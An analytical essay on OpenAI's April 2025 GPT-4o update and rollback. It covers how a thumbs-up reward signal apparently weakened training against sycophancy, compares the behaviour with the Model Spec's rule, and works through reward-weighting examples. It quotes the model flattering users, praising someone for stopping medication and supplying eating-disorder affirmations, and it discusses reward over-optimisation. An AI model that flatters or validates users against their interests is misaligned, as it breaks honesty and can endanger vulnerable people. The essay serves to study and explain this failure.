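# The April 2025 GPT-4o sycophancy rollback: a written specification against a reward signal

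## The update, the rollback and the training terms needed

In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, the default language model in its chatbot ChatGPT, then withdrew the update within days because the new version flattered people and endorsed their bad ideas. Complaints spread on X and Reddit over a weekend, OpenAI's chief executive Sam Altman publicly admitted the fault, and the company published two explanations in the following week. OpenAI's Model Spec, a public document describing how its models are meant to behave, already included an instruction not to be sycophantic.

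*Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the second and longer of OpenAI's explanations, counts five major updates to GPT-4o's personality and helpfulness since the model's launch in ChatGPT in May 2024. OpenAI presented the April update as modest. The 25 April entry in its *Model Release Notes* lists better timing in saving memories about the user, stronger problem-solving in science and mathematics, and "subtle changes to the way it responds". Altman announced on X that the update had "improved both intelligence and personality", according to Neowin (2025), which added that OpenAI offered no new benchmark scores because it found the gains hard to quantify.

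The rollout began on Thursday 24 April and finished on Friday 25 April. OpenAI spent the next two days watching early usage and user feedback, and by Sunday 27 April it had concluded that the model's behaviour fell short of its expectations. Altman wrote that day that "the last couple of GPT-4o updates" had made the personality "too sycophant-y and annoying" (Live Science, *'Annoying' version of ChatGPT pulled after chatbot wouldn't stop flattering users*, 2025). Late that night OpenAI changed the system prompt, the standing instructions it places before every conversation. Aidan McLaughlin, a model designer at the company, called this "our first fix" on X, according to VentureBeat (2025).

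On Monday 28 April OpenAI began replacing the new model with the previous version. The full rollback took around 24 hours because the company wanted to keep the service stable. On 29 April Altman wrote that the rollback was complete for free users and that paid users would follow, in a post reproduced in Neowin's *OpenAI rolls back GPT-4o update after backlash, explains what went wrong* (2025). Engadget's *OpenAI rolls back update that made ChatGPT an ass-kissing weirdo* (2025) reported that everyone had the older model by late that Tuesday. OpenAI published a short explanation on 29 April and a longer one on Friday 2 May.

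Accounts differ on which version of the model the rollback restored. Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025), in *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, a New York Times investigation based on interviews with more than 40 current and former employees, identify it as a version from late March 2025. *The User Is Always… a Genius!* (2025), a newsletter article from the teaching company DeepLearning.AI, names a version from November 2024. The late-March date is more likely, because OpenAI wrote that it went back to "the previous GPT‑4o version", and its release notes show an update on 27 March directly before April's. If so, Altman's complaint about "the last couple of" updates also covered the restored model.

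Neither of OpenAI's explanations gives the number of people who talked to the updated model. The first, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, cites 500 million people using ChatGPT each week. That is closer to an upper limit than to a count of those affected, because it covers the whole product, users could choose among six other models at the time, and the update was fully live for only about four days.

### What users reported

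Much of the behaviour was merely silly. When one user proposed a business selling literal "shit on a stick", ChatGPT called the plan "not just smart — it's genius" and said the product was really a feeling, according to Futurism's *Sycophancy R Us*. The developer and blogger Willison (2025) traced the exchange to a Reddit post. According to the post's title, ChatGPT also encouraged its author to put $30,000 into the idea.

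Another user invented a version of the trolley problem, the philosophical puzzle about diverting a runaway tram, and claimed to have sacrificed three cows and two cats to save a toaster. CNN (2025) reported that ChatGPT told the user they had made a clear choice and added, "That's not 'wrong' — it's just revealing." The prompt was a joke and nobody was at risk, but ChatGPT treated the decision as settled and replied approvingly, a habit that matters more when someone could be harmed.

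The same habit turned up where approval could do damage. CNN also reported the case of a user who wrote that they had stopped taking their medication and were on a spiritual awakening journey. ChatGPT replied, "I am so proud of you. And — I honor your journey." And a user who pretended to have an eating disorder described welcoming hunger pangs and dizziness, then asked for affirmations that celebrated this state. ChatGPT supplied them, among them "I celebrate the clean burn of hunger; it forges me anew." Bloomberg reported that exchange, according to *The User Is Always… a Genius!*

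All four of these exchanges come from users, and none can be checked now. A screenshot of the end of a conversation does not show earlier messages, saved memories or personal instructions that may have shaped the reply, and the same prompt can produce a different answer on the next attempt. The prompts also cannot be retried in ChatGPT, because OpenAI withdrew the update in April 2025 and retired GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February 2026.

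The evidence for some of the most alarming examples is also weaker than later accounts suggest. VentureBeat printed a reply in which ChatGPT praised someone for stopping their medication and for leaving their family over radio signals coming through the walls. VentureBeat presented the message as an example prompt written by @AISafetyMemes, an account that often criticises AI. Three months later, Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* (2025) listed it as a case in which "a user claimed" these things, without mentioning that it was a test. VentureBeat also reported an allegation that ChatGPT had endorsed terrorism, but offered only the user's own description of the screenshots as evidence.

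The evidence for the general pattern is better than the evidence for any single exchange. In *OpenAI reversed an update that made ChatGPT a suck-up*, Fortune reporter Sharon Goldman (2025) describes meeting the milder form in her own work. When she asked for feedback on an outline, ChatGPT called her material "amazing", "absolutely pivotal" and "a game-changer". She enjoyed the praise until she began to wonder whether ChatGPT would ever tell her that an idea was second-rate. OpenAI confirmed that the update had made the model noticeably more sycophantic, so the screenshots matter mainly as illustrations.

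### What counts as sycophancy

Researchers often use the word "sycophancy" narrowly. A Stanford paper that Goldman quotes describes models that "sacrifice truthfulness for user agreement", as when a model gives a correct answer and switches to a wrong one after the user objects. This kind of failure is convenient to study because there is a correct answer to check against, but most of the April exchanges have none. No fact makes "I honor your journey" false, and the user who feigned an eating disorder got what they had asked for.

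OpenAI's description of the problem widened between its two explanations. On 29 April it called the update "overly flattering or agreeable", which is a complaint about tone. On 2 May it wrote that the model had also aimed to please by validating doubts, fuelling anger, urging impulsive actions and reinforcing negative emotions, and it tied these to mental health, emotional over-reliance and risky behaviour. The second description concerns what users may do after reading a reply, so it covers the medication and eating-disorder cases, which the first would miss. Sycophancy here means a model's tendency to flatter users or agree with them when accuracy or their interests call for something else.

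### How a model acquires its manner

A language model starts out as a base model, trained on a very large body of text to predict what comes next. It can continue a piece of text, but it has no consistent way of answering a person who wants help. Post-training is the further training that makes it an assistant, and OpenAI described the steps in its explanation of 2 May.

OpenAI first trains the base model on a broad set of ideal responses, some written by people and some by existing models, so that it learns to produce similar answers. This step is called supervised fine-tuning.

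The next stage is reinforcement learning. The model writes several responses to a prompt, and the training system scores each one and adjusts the model to make higher-scoring responses more likely and lower-scoring ones less likely. Repeated over many prompts, this can change a model's manner a lot without anybody writing a new rule for it. The model does more of whatever the scores reward, whether or not the people who designed the scores intended it.

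The scores come from several sources, each called a reward signal. OpenAI lists the questions it tries to capture: whether answers are correct, whether they are helpful, whether they accord with the Model Spec, whether they are safe, and whether users like them. It combines the signals with weights, and by its own account the choice of signals and their relative weights shapes the behaviour that comes out. OpenAI has not published the formula. The simplest form would be a weighted sum,

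R = w₁r₁ + w₂r₂ + … + wₙrₙ,

where each r is the score a response gets from one signal and each w is the weight of that signal.

An example with invented numbers shows how the weights on reward signals can determine which answer training favors. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that a user mockingly asked ChatGPT about opening a "soggy cereal cafe" and was told that the idea "has potential". Suppose that in training the model had written two answers, one frank and one flattering. A signal for accuracy and helpfulness gives the frank answer 0.8 and the flattering one 0.6. A signal for how much users like the answer gives them 0.4 and 0.9. With a weight of 1 on the first signal and 0.2 on the second, the frank answer wins by 0.88 to 0.78. If the second weight rises to 0.6, the flattering answer wins by 1.14 to 1.04. The order flips at a weight of 0.4, so a change in weight alone can make training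 favor flattery without anyone deciding that flattery is acceptable.

OpenAI says its April 2025 update to GPT-4o added a reward signal built from users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and that this helped weaken the main reward signal, which had held sycophancy in check. The update also included other changes. For each GPT-4o update in ChatGPT, engineers do new post-training, often testing many small adjustments separately and then combining them into a single model.

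A system prompt can be edited without retraining the model, so OpenAI could change it on the Sunday night, a day before it began to replace the model. An offline evaluation runs a candidate model on a fixed set of prompts before release to test areas such as mathematics, coding and personality. An A/B test gives the candidate to a small number of users and compares their ratings, preferences between paired answers and usage with those of people on the current model.

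OpenAI's stated policy covered all of the reported behaviour. Nolan (2025), in *Sam Altman says OpenAI will fix ChatGPT’s ‘annoying’ new personality*, quoted the relevant passage of the Model Spec on 29 April, while paid users were still waiting for the older model. Steven Adler, a former safety researcher at OpenAI, told Goldman that the Spec was the core of the company's approach to alignment, the effort to make models behave as their developers intend, and that it had "an entire section on how the model shouldn't be sycophantic". The trained model broke this rule even though OpenAI counted agreement with the Spec among the things its training scores are supposed to capture.

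## What the Model Spec required and how it was meant to reach the model

The Model Spec in force during the rollout (OpenAI, 2025) was dated 11 April 2025, thirteen days before the new GPT-4o began to reach users. OpenAI had published a first draft in May 2024 and a greatly expanded version on 12 February 2025, which already included the rule against sycophancy. The Decoder's *OpenAI is thinking about a "grown-up mode"*, a news report on the February version, mentioned the wish for a less sycophantic ChatGPT in its headline. By the time of the April update, the rule had been in writing for at least ten weeks.

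### The rule and its examples

As Steven Adler noted, the Model Spec devotes an entire section to sycophancy. The section, "Don't be sycophantic", comes directly after the one on lying and has three paragraphs and three worked examples. The first paragraph gives the reason for the rule, that sycophancy "erodes trust", and adds that the assistant exists to help users, "not flatter them or agree with them all the time".

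The rest of the rule separates factual questions from questions of judgement. On factual questions, the facts in the reply should not depend on how the user phrases the question. If the user includes an opinion, the assistant may acknowledge it or ask about it, but should not change its stance just to agree. Changing a factual answer in this way is the narrow kind of sycophancy that researchers usually measure. On questions of judgement, the assistant should state its assumptions and give a reasoned view. When a user wants a critique of their work, it should give constructive feedback and behave like a "firm sounding board", not "a sponge that doles out praise".

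One example shows how strict this is. A user asks for an opinion on the haiku "10:30 pm, hotel room, mcrib fries & mcflurry", which does not follow the traditional pattern of five, seven and five syllables. The reply that OpenAI marks as compliant praises the poem's specificity and late-night mood, suggests adding a sensory detail such as the warmth of the fries, and mentions in passing that the poem departs from the 5-7-5 pattern. The reply marked as a violation is also pleasant, beginning "I like it!" and calling the poem "simple but evocative". OpenAI's only complaint is that this reply doesn't mention the syllable pattern.

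The threshold for breaking the rule is low. The bad reply contains no falsehood and little exaggeration, but it breaks the rule by omitting one mild, relevant criticism. By this standard, ChatGPT's praise for Goldman's outline and for the novelty business breaks the rule by a wide margin, as does much ordinary chatbot politeness.

Another example is less clear. A user quotes a one-sentence definition of the US electoral college and adds that it seems "kind of bad". In the compliant reply, the assistant calls the definition accurate and short, then lists what a fuller version could include. OpenAI also gives two violations. In the one labeled "Sycophantic", the assistant contradicts the user and calls the definition great. In the one labeled "Not constructive", it agrees with the user that the definition is lacking. The labels look swapped, though whoever wrote the example may have assumed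 that the user had written the definition, so that praising it counts as flattery. Both replies fail either way, so a swap would not affect a pass-or-fail score, but the example is a poor guide to what OpenAI means by "sycophantic".

The neighbouring section on lying forbids even "white lies" told to make someone feel better. In its example, a user who has cheated on his girlfriend asks whether she will ever forgive him. The reply "I'm sure she'll forgive you if you're truly sorry" counts as a violation, and OpenAI's note explains that the model is lying to reduce the user's anxiety. Several of the April replies offered similar comfort.

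The three examples in the sycophancy section concern a poem, a definition and a question about presidents. None involves a user who is ill, distressed or about to do something dangerous, although the section's general sentence about flattery and agreement covers the user who had stopped taking medication. The section did not illustrate the harms OpenAI described on 2 May, when it wrote that the update had fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions.

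### Who could switch the rule off

The Spec gives every instruction an authority level, and higher-level instructions override lower-level ones. Neither developers nor users can override platform rules, and OpenAI's system messages had the same rank in April 2025. Instructions from developers, the companies and programmers who build products on OpenAI's models, rank next, followed by instructions from users and then guidelines. Quoted text, tool output and the assistant's earlier messages have no authority. The Spec's defaults also have levels, so developers and users know which ones they can change.

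The rule against sycophancy is a user-level default, which users and developers can override only explicitly. A user who wants only praise for a poem has to ask for it, for example by saying "Tell me only what you like about my poem"; sounding proud of the poem isn't enough. The assistant may treat guidelines, by contrast, as overridden based on context or the user's history. In OpenAI's example, a user who asks the model to talk like a realistic pirate implicitly overrides the guideline against swearing. OpenAI explained in *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) that user-level defaults such as truthfulness "shouldn't quietly drift based on vibes", because an explicit instruction keeps the change visible.

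Few of the users in the reported April exchanges seem to have given such an instruction. One presented a business plan, one reported a decision about a toaster, and one announced that they had stopped taking their medication. Goldman asked for feedback on an outline, which is the situation the rule describes. The user who came closest to giving one feigned an eating disorder and asked outright for affirmations celebrating hunger. Such a request can override a user-level rule about praise, but not platform rules, which among other things forbid behaviour that could cause "direct physical harm to people".

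The version of the Spec that OpenAI (2025) published in October includes a similar case. A user who hates their body asks how to starve without others noticing. In the reply that follows the Spec, the assistant offers sympathy, says that starvation is neither healthy nor sustainable, and suggests looking for alternatives.

The behaviour spread with the update, and OpenAI traced it to training. Some users may have had saved instructions asking for encouragement, but those cannot explain either fact.

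Users' ratings do not override the rule either, because a thumbs-up comes after the reply and contains no request. If a user's tone does not permit flattery in that user's own conversation, other people's approval in other conversations can hardly permit it. But the authority levels rank only the instructions that apply in a conversation, not the signals that OpenAI uses in training. A preference too weak to override the rule in a chat could still, through training, change the model that was supposed to follow it.

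### Whether the wish for warmth pulled the other way

Other parts of the Spec encourage agreeableness. OpenAI's *Sharing the latest Model Spec* (2025), the February announcement, describes the assistant's default style as "warm, empathetic, and helpful". In the April version, a section called "Be engaging" says the assistant should show curiosity about the user and ask follow-up questions in casual conversation. When a user says that ChatGPT is their favourite AI, the assistant should accept the compliment gracefully, and deflecting it counts as a violation. In a section on condescension, a user calls Massachusetts their favourite state, and the assistant breaks the rule if it points out that Massachusetts is technically a commonwealth.

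A model could learn from such examples that correcting people is rude. In the text as a whole, however, avoiding flattery takes priority. OpenAI put the rule on condescension at guideline level, below the rule on sycophancy. The section on lying allows natural answers to pleasantries, citing "Be engaging", but the next sentence rules out white lies, citing "Don't be sycophantic". The April replies also conflicted with other style rules. By default, the assistant should avoid hyperbole and sound like "a colleague, rather than a close personal friend", and calling a joke product "genius" breaks both rules.

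So the Spec did not call for the sycophancy users got. The pull towards warmth could still have affected training if the people or models scoring the answers noticed warmth more easily than a missing criticism. OpenAI has published nothing that would settle whether this happened.

### Four ways a specification can act on a model

A developer can use a specification in several ways. It can train the model on the specification's text, so that the model learns the rules as it learns other material in its training data. It can score the model's answers against the specification and use the scores as a reward signal in reinforcement learning. It can test finished models against the specification. It can also publish the specification as a statement of what it intends, though publication alone does not change the model. A specification may serve all four purposes, but the evidence that the Model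 Spec did so for GPT-4o is uneven.

The last of these has the clearest support. OpenAI wrote in *Introducing the Model Spec* (2024) that people should be able to understand and discuss the choices behind a model's behaviour, and it later released the text into the public domain. In 2026 OpenAI called the Spec "an interface, not an implementation" and wrote that its primary audience was humans, not the model. This seems to conflict with the April 2025 version, in which OpenAI described everything after the overview as "direct instructions to the model". The two descriptions are compatible if OpenAI writes the rules as instructions but relies on other means to make the model follow them.

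In its explanation of 2 May, OpenAI listed agreement with the Spec among its reward signals, which is the best available evidence that the rule against sycophancy reached GPT-4o during training. The weight of that signal is unknown, as is the share of the Spec score that depended on sycophancy, one rule among dozens. A flattering answer that was lawful, safe and well formatted might have lost very little reward.

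The evidence that OpenAI trained GPT-4o on the text of the Model Spec itself is weak. The April version includes a rule that the assistant should follow the version of the Spec "that it was trained on", which implies that OpenAI trained at least some models on it in some sense. OpenAI also writes in the overview, "We are training our models to align to the principles in the Model Spec." That sentence doesn't specify a model or a method, and it would be true even if OpenAI only used the Spec to score answers.

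OpenAI has been more specific about how it trains its reasoning models, which work through a problem in a chain of thought before they answer. In December 2024 it described deliberative alignment, in which it teaches these models the text of its safety specifications and then trains them to reason about the relevant passages before replying. In principle, a model can then recall a rule and apply it to a situation that never came up in training.

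Guo and Wolfe (2026) note in *Introducing Model Spec Evals*, on OpenAI's alignment research blog, that GPT-4o is not a reasoning model. The documents on the Spec and the April update contain no claim that OpenAI trained GPT-4o by deliberative alignment, and the published version of that method covered safety policies, which would not obviously include a rule about praising haikus. A model without this training may still have learned the rule from scored answers, but only as a tendency, which further training on a different score can weaken even if the Spec's text stays the same.

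### The caveat about production models

In the April overview, OpenAI wrote, "Our production models do not yet fully reflect the Model Spec," and promised to keep bringing them closer to it. Readers in April 2025 therefore had warning that ChatGPT might break any given rule.

In 2026 OpenAI gave four reasons why a model's behaviour may differ from the Model Spec. Training may lag behind changes to the text, which usually describes behaviour up to three months ahead. Training can inadvertently teach behaviour that conflicts with the Spec. Training cannot cover every situation that users bring. And a model can give the right answers in training for unintended reasons, then behave differently in new situations.

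A lag between the Spec and the model is a poor explanation for the April update. The sycophancy rule had been published only ten weeks earlier, so some delay would have been within OpenAI's usual range, but a lagging model should move towards the rule as training catches up. GPT-4o moved away from it in a single update. This fits the case where training teaches the wrong behaviour, which OpenAI says it treats as "a serious bug" and fixes by changing either the model or the Spec. The caveat in the overview was true, but it described models that did not yet follow the Spec fully and gave readers no reason to expect a model to start following it less.

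### Testing models against the Spec

OpenAI had also begun to measure its models against the Spec before the April update. In its announcement of 12 February, it described a set of challenging prompts that tested how well models followed "each principle in the Model Spec". Models generated the prompts, experts reviewed them, and the set included both typical and more complex scenarios. OpenAI reported significant improvement over its best system of May 2024. It acknowledged that policy changes might explain part of the difference, but believed most of it came from better alignment.

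This set presumably included prompts on sycophancy, since OpenAI said that it covered each principle and the rule was in the Spec published that day. OpenAI released the prompts publicly, but the text of the announcement gives no score for any single principle, so it offers no evidence on how well GPT-4o followed this one. Including a prompt in a general collection is also not the same as checking a model before release, and OpenAI admitted in May that it had no deployment test tracking sycophancy. In a comment reproduced in *GPT-4o Sycophancy Post Mortem*, a compilation of reactions to that admission, Adler hoped that OpenAI would now make sure it had evaluations for all the goals in the Spec.

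OpenAI published something close to that eleven months later. Guo and Wolfe describe 596 prompts that test 225 clauses across every section of the Spec, excluding images and agentic settings. Each prompt comes with a short note on what counts as compliance. GPT-5 Thinking, a later OpenAI model, reads the Spec, the conversation and the note, then scores the reply from 1 to 7. It does this five times, and the reply passes if the median is 6 or 7.

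GPT-4o passed 72% of the prompts, the lowest share of the six models tested. The reasoning model o3 passed 80%, and the GPT-5 models passed between 82% and 89%. In the earlier generations, reasoning models did better than non-reasoning ones, which would be consistent with reading and reasoning about rules being helpful. But the models differ in many other ways, and the later GPT-5.3 Instant reached 84%.

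These figures are weak evidence about GPT-4o in April 2025. Guo and Wolfe do not name the version they tested, and it was graded against a Spec that OpenAI had revised several times since training the model. They also warn against taking the absolute scores too seriously, because they do not weight the prompts by importance or by how often such situations occur. The suite has fewer than three prompts per clause, which gives what they call a "low-resolution view", and their article reports no separate score for sycophancy. Still, GPT-4o failed more than a quarter of prompts that they describe as everyday and simple.

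*SpecEval* (2025), a paper on whether models comply with their developers' published specifications, cites the April update as an example of the gap between what developers promise and how their models behave, and uses it to argue for third-party testing.

### What OpenAI changed after the incident

The October 2025 version keeps the rule's three paragraphs and its examples unchanged, including the puzzling electoral college labels, as one would expect if OpenAI thought the fault lay in the model and not in the wording. OpenAI changed the rules around it instead.

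In September 2025 OpenAI renamed the top authority level from platform to root and placed it above its own system messages, so some rules now bind the company's instructions too. The rule against sycophancy remained at user level. The same update added a section called "No other objectives", which OpenAI later described as a commitment to optimise replies for users' benefit, not for revenue or "non-beneficial time-on-site". This revision comes closest to addressing the cause of the April failure, because it concerns what OpenAI optimises for. But it might not have ruled out a reward based on thumbs-up ratings, since a company can sincerely take a rating as a sign that the user benefited.

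The October update dealt more directly with the dangerous replies. OpenAI extended the self-harm section to signs of delusion and mania, with examples in which the assistant acknowledges a person's feelings without reinforcing ungrounded beliefs. It also added a root-level section, "Respect real-world ties", against relationships with the assistant that undermine a user's human ones. In one example, a user feels like giving up on friends who never understand them, and the assistant would break the rule by answering that people can let you down and that it might be easier to rely on the conversation with ChatGPT.

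That reply is sycophantic in the sense OpenAI described in May 2025, because it validates a doubt and deepens reliance on the chatbot. It also breaks a rule, in place since October 2025, that no user or developer can override. Plain flattery still falls under a default that a user can switch off. OpenAI has in effect split the problem it described in May, with firmer protection where agreement could isolate someone.

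By 2026 OpenAI also cited an explicit note in the Spec about the conflict between honesty and the section "Be warm". Under that note, the assistant should follow norms of politeness but not tell white lies that amount to sycophancy. The April 2025 version had required the same behavior through its cross-references.

OpenAI's notes on the two later updates mention no change to the sycophancy section. The December 2025 update added principles for users under 18. The 18 August 2026 update clarified, among other things, how the assistant should handle "false or unsupported premises". This is close to the factual half of the rule, where a user's question contains a mistaken belief.

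## OpenAI's explanation of the training failure

OpenAI explained the cause twice, and users' ratings play a different part in each explanation. On 29 April 2025 it blamed its emphasis on short-term feedback. Three days later it described several changes that had each seemed an improvement but together weakened the main check on flattery. The second explanation is longer, more specific and much more hedged.

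### Two roles for the thumbs-up

In its first explanation, OpenAI wrote that it shapes a model's behaviour starting from the principles in the Model Spec, and teaches models "how to apply these principles" with signals such as thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. On this account, users' ratings show the model how to follow the Spec in practice. OpenAI said it had focused too much on short-term feedback and had not fully accounted for how people's use of ChatGPT changes over time. As a result, it wrote, GPT-4o leaned towards replies that were "overly supportive but disingenuous".

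The second explanation lists the Spec third and the ratings fifth among the qualities that OpenAI tries to reward. The list ends with "and so on", and OpenAI does not rank its items. Since all the signals count towards one combined score, a gain on one can make up for a loss on another. The 29 April explanation had presented the ratings as a way to teach the model to follow the Spec, but in the 2 May explanation they compete with the primary reward signal, which OpenAI says had kept flattery down.

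User ratings can train a model to follow the Spec only where people happen to like what it requires. They might work well for clarity, since people dislike confusing answers. But a user who clicks the thumbs-up has probably never read the Spec and isn't asked whether the reply complied with it. On sycophancy, ratings and the Spec conflict almost by definition, because the Spec requires the model to withhold praise that people would enjoy.

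OpenAI's explanations also leave it unclear whether the use of ratings in training was new. On 29 April the company described it in the present tense, as part of its normal training, but on 2 May it wrote that the update "introduced" the signal. Willison was surprised that this appeared to be the first such use, since OpenAI had been collecting the ratings for a couple of years. Ryan Lowe, a former OpenAI researcher, also took it to be the first. He was glad the company had shared more, but considered any training on thumbs-up data risky because nobody understands all the ways it can go wrong.

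OpenAI did not write "for the first time", and the statements are compatible if the ratings had previously influenced training in some other way, such as by helping engineers choose between candidate models, but OpenAI has not said that they did. If the model that the rollback restored had also learned from ratings in some form, then the use of ratings alone cannot explain why the April version was worse, and only the new way of using them could.

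### How firmly OpenAI made each claim

The explanation of 2 May contains several causal claims, and OpenAI's confidence varies from one to the next.

| Claim | OpenAI's qualification |
|---|---|
| The update added a reward signal built from ratings | None |
| Changes to user feedback, memory and fresher data, "among others", each contributed | "early assessment"; "may have played a part" |
| Together the changes weakened the primary reward signal | "we believe" |
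| The primary reward signal had been holding sycophancy in check | None |
| User feedback favours agreeable replies | "can sometimes" |
| User feedback amplified the shift | "likely" |
| Memory makes the effects of sycophancy worse | "in some cases"; no evidence of a broad increase |

OpenAI states without hedging which signals it used in training and that the primary signal had been holding sycophancy in check. Its word is good evidence for the first claim, because it knows how it trained its own model. To know the second, it would need to have measured sycophancy in earlier versions or trained a model without that signal. It reported doing neither, and it admitted that it had no deployment test for sycophancy. Altman's complaint about "the last couple of" updates also suggests that the primary signal was already failing to some degree to limit sycophancy before the April update.

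The word "amplifying" gives the ratings a smaller role than most retellings do. Read literally, it means that the combination of changes caused a shift and the ratings probably made it larger. Georgetown Law restated this as OpenAI having "applied heavier weights on user satisfaction metrics" and called the result reward hacking, which means getting a high score by exploiting a flaw in the scoring. Adding a signal raises its weight from zero, but OpenAI published no weights. If the designers meant to reward replies that users liked, a model that produced such replies was not exploiting a flaw. A later polemic, *OpenAI’s myopia just keeps causing alignment problems*, drops the hedges and traces GPT-4o's sycophancy to the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons.

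OpenAI's own account also became simpler. In a company podcast on 1 July 2025, transcribed as *Inside ChatGPT, AI assistants, and building at OpenAI* (2025), chief research officer Mark Chen described a "very complicated mix of reward models". He said that OpenAI trains the model to respond in ways that would earn more thumbs-up ratings, and that a signal like that can make a model more sycophantic "if balanced incorrectly". He did not mention memory or fresher data, but he was answering a host's question for a general audience, so the omission is weak evidence that OpenAI had ruled them out.

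Chen's use of the present tense suggests that OpenAI kept using the ratings as a reward after the rollback. OpenAI had not promised to remove them in either explanation. In the first, it promised to revise how it collects and uses feedback, with more weight on long-term satisfaction. Zvi Mowshowitz, a blogger who writes about AI, wrote in May that he could find no commitment to stop using ratings as a reward, and he thought this left the underlying problem in place.

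### Memory and fresher data

OpenAI did not explain how memory or fresher data could weaken a reward signal, which is less obvious than how ratings could push a model towards flattery.

Memory lets ChatGPT draw on a person's earlier conversations, so it can affect replies without any change in training. In the newsletter essay *Sycophancy and the art of the model*, Lambert (2025), a post-training researcher, takes OpenAI's remark about memory to mean that saved facts and personal instructions make the flattery worse for some users but change nothing for most. Lambert adds that OpenAI would find this very hard to test, because it would need to invent users who together covered the normal range of use.

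Willison had already been suspicious of the memory feature, and concluded from the second explanation that it might be part of the cause, though not definitively. Mowshowitz went further and predicted that memory would make sycophancy more effective, since the model would know which answers flatter a particular person. OpenAI's wording is consistent with that prediction. A model could flatter no more often than before and still do more harm each time, because the flattery is better suited to the user.

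OpenAI mentions fresher data only once in its explanation. Newer text and example answers may have changed what the model tended to write before reinforcement learning began, so that training with the same reward signals started from a worse point.

### How three small changes could add up

OpenAI's central idea, that changes which looked good separately went wrong together, can be made exact with a standard idealisation of reinforcement learning. Training pushes up the average reward of the model's answers, but charges a price for moving away from the model it began with. The price is a constant b times the KL divergence, a measure of how far one set of probabilities lies from another. For a given prompt, training looks for the probabilities p(y) that maximise

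Σ p(y) r(y) − b Σ p(y) ln[p(y)/p₀(y)],

where r(y) is the combined reward for answer y and p₀(y) is that answer's probability at the start. Setting the derivative to zero, while keeping the probabilities summing to 1, makes r(y) − b ln[p(y)/p₀(y)] the same for every answer. Rearranging gives

p(y) ∝ p₀(y) exp(r(y)/b).

An answer's final probability is therefore proportional to its starting probability times exp(reward/b). The smaller b is, the further training moves the model from its starting point toward high-reward answers. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) starts from the same formula, with β in place of 1/b. RLHF stands for reinforcement learning from human feedback. *Unifying ICL, SFT, KL-Regularized RL Through a Bayesian Lens* (2026) also gives the formula but cautions that many algorithms in practical use only approximate it. OpenAI has not said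 what objective it uses, and every number in the following example is invented.

Suppose a user asks for an opinion on a business plan and the model has two possible answers, one candid and one flattering, equally likely at first. If the candid answer gets m more reward than the flattering one, the flattering answer appears with probability 1/(1 + exp(m/b)). With b = 0.2 and m = 0.6, it appears 4.7% of the time. Suppose engineers then make three separate changes, each of which reduces m by 0.25.

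| Changes made | Margin for candour | Flattering answer appears |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.60 | 4.7% |
| One | 0.35 | 14.8% |
| Two | 0.10 | 37.8% |
| Three | −0.15 | 67.9% |

Each change multiplies the odds of the flattering answer by exp(0.25/0.2), or about 3.5, and the three together multiply them by about 43. The first change adds 10 percentage points to the share of flattering answers, the second 23 and the third 30, because the same change in odds shifts the share most when the two answers are about equally likely. Testing each change alone and adding up the results would predict a share of about 35%, roughly half the true figure. Flattery becomes the usual answer only when all three changes are combined.

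Flattery can also become much more common while the reward still favours candour. After two changes, the flattering answer is eight times as frequent as at the start, though the candid one still scores higher. OpenAI's description of a weakening in the primary signal's influence covers this case without any signal having to dominate the rest.

The three changes don't all have to be changes to the reward. If fresher data made the flattering answer 3.5 times as likely as the candid one before reinforcement learning began, it would have the same effect as cutting the margin by 0.25. The result also depends on how strongly training optimizes for reward. The three changes raise the flattering share from 0.2% to 82% when b = 0.1, but only from 18% to 59% when b = 0.4.

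The example counts against OpenAI on one point. Flattering answers triple, from 4.7% to 14.8%, and a test that counted them would probably have caught the increase. Each change could look harmless alone only because the tests measured something else, such as how well the model recalled facts about the user. OpenAI's statement that the changes "had looked beneficial individually" is therefore weak evidence about how much flattery each one caused.

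The example also treats the effects as exactly equal and independent. Shapira and colleagues make a similar simplification by assuming unlimited preference data and perfect optimisation, and they warn that real systems depart from both in ways that could alter the predicted effect. The arithmetic therefore shows that OpenAI's account is possible without any strange interaction between the changes, but not that it is what happened.

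### Whether the primary signal favoured candour

The example starts with a reward that favours candid answers over sycophantic ones by a wide margin, because OpenAI says its primary reward signal had held sycophancy in check. Research on other reward models suggests that this margin would vary widely between prompts.

Shapira and colleagues added a user's mistaken belief to factual questions. For each question, they generated 64 answers that went along with the mistake and 64 that corrected it, then scored them with publicly available reward models. On roughly 30–40% of the prompts, the agreeing answers got the higher average score. They then had a model write several answers to each prompt and kept the one that scored highest. As the number of answers grew, agreement with the mistake became more common on the prompts where agreeing answers had scored higher and rarer on the others.

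If OpenAI's primary signal resembled these reward models, it would have discouraged sycophancy on most prompts and encouraged it on a large minority. A favourable average would hide that minority. If the signal's preference against sycophancy weakened slightly, it would first start encouraging sycophancy on the prompts where it had only narrowly discouraged it. The comparison is loose because the reward models were tested on factual questions with right answers, and most of the April complaints concerned praise and encouragement. OpenAI has also not said whether its primary signal learns from human preferences at all.

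The same paper suggests a reason to think that ratings from ChatGPT users favour agreement more than other human feedback does. Every thumbs-up in ChatGPT comes from the user who wrote the prompt. Someone who judges answers to their own prompt will tend to prefer an answer that shares their mistake, whereas a separate judge may not share it. The paper presents this explanation as a conjecture and does not test it. Lambert quotes John Schulman, a co-founder of OpenAI, making much the same point, that sycophancy probably results when the same person writes the prompts and labels the answers, especially when that person is the user.

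### Why the weights alone would not settle it

Lambert infers that OpenAI trained a separate reward model to predict users' ratings. Reward models usually learn from pairs of answers in which a person has picked the better one. A thumbs-up applies to a single answer, so this model would have to learn from answers rated one at a time, which Lambert calls unusual but feasible. He thinks this reward was too easy to over-optimise, meaning that GPT-4o learned to raise its predicted ratings in ways that did not improve its answers. He writes that reinforcement learning with several rewards "will always hillclimb on the simplest one".

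"Always" is too strong, but experiments support a weaker version. In *GDPO*, a paper from the chip company NVIDIA, Liu, Dong and colleagues (2026) studied training on a weighted sum of several rewards, like the one used earlier to illustrate OpenAI's signals. They found that when one goal is much easier than the others, the model often concentrates on it whatever the weights. Making the weight on the hard goal much larger helps, but not reliably. They got better results by giving the easy reward only when the answer had already passed a threshold on the hard one.

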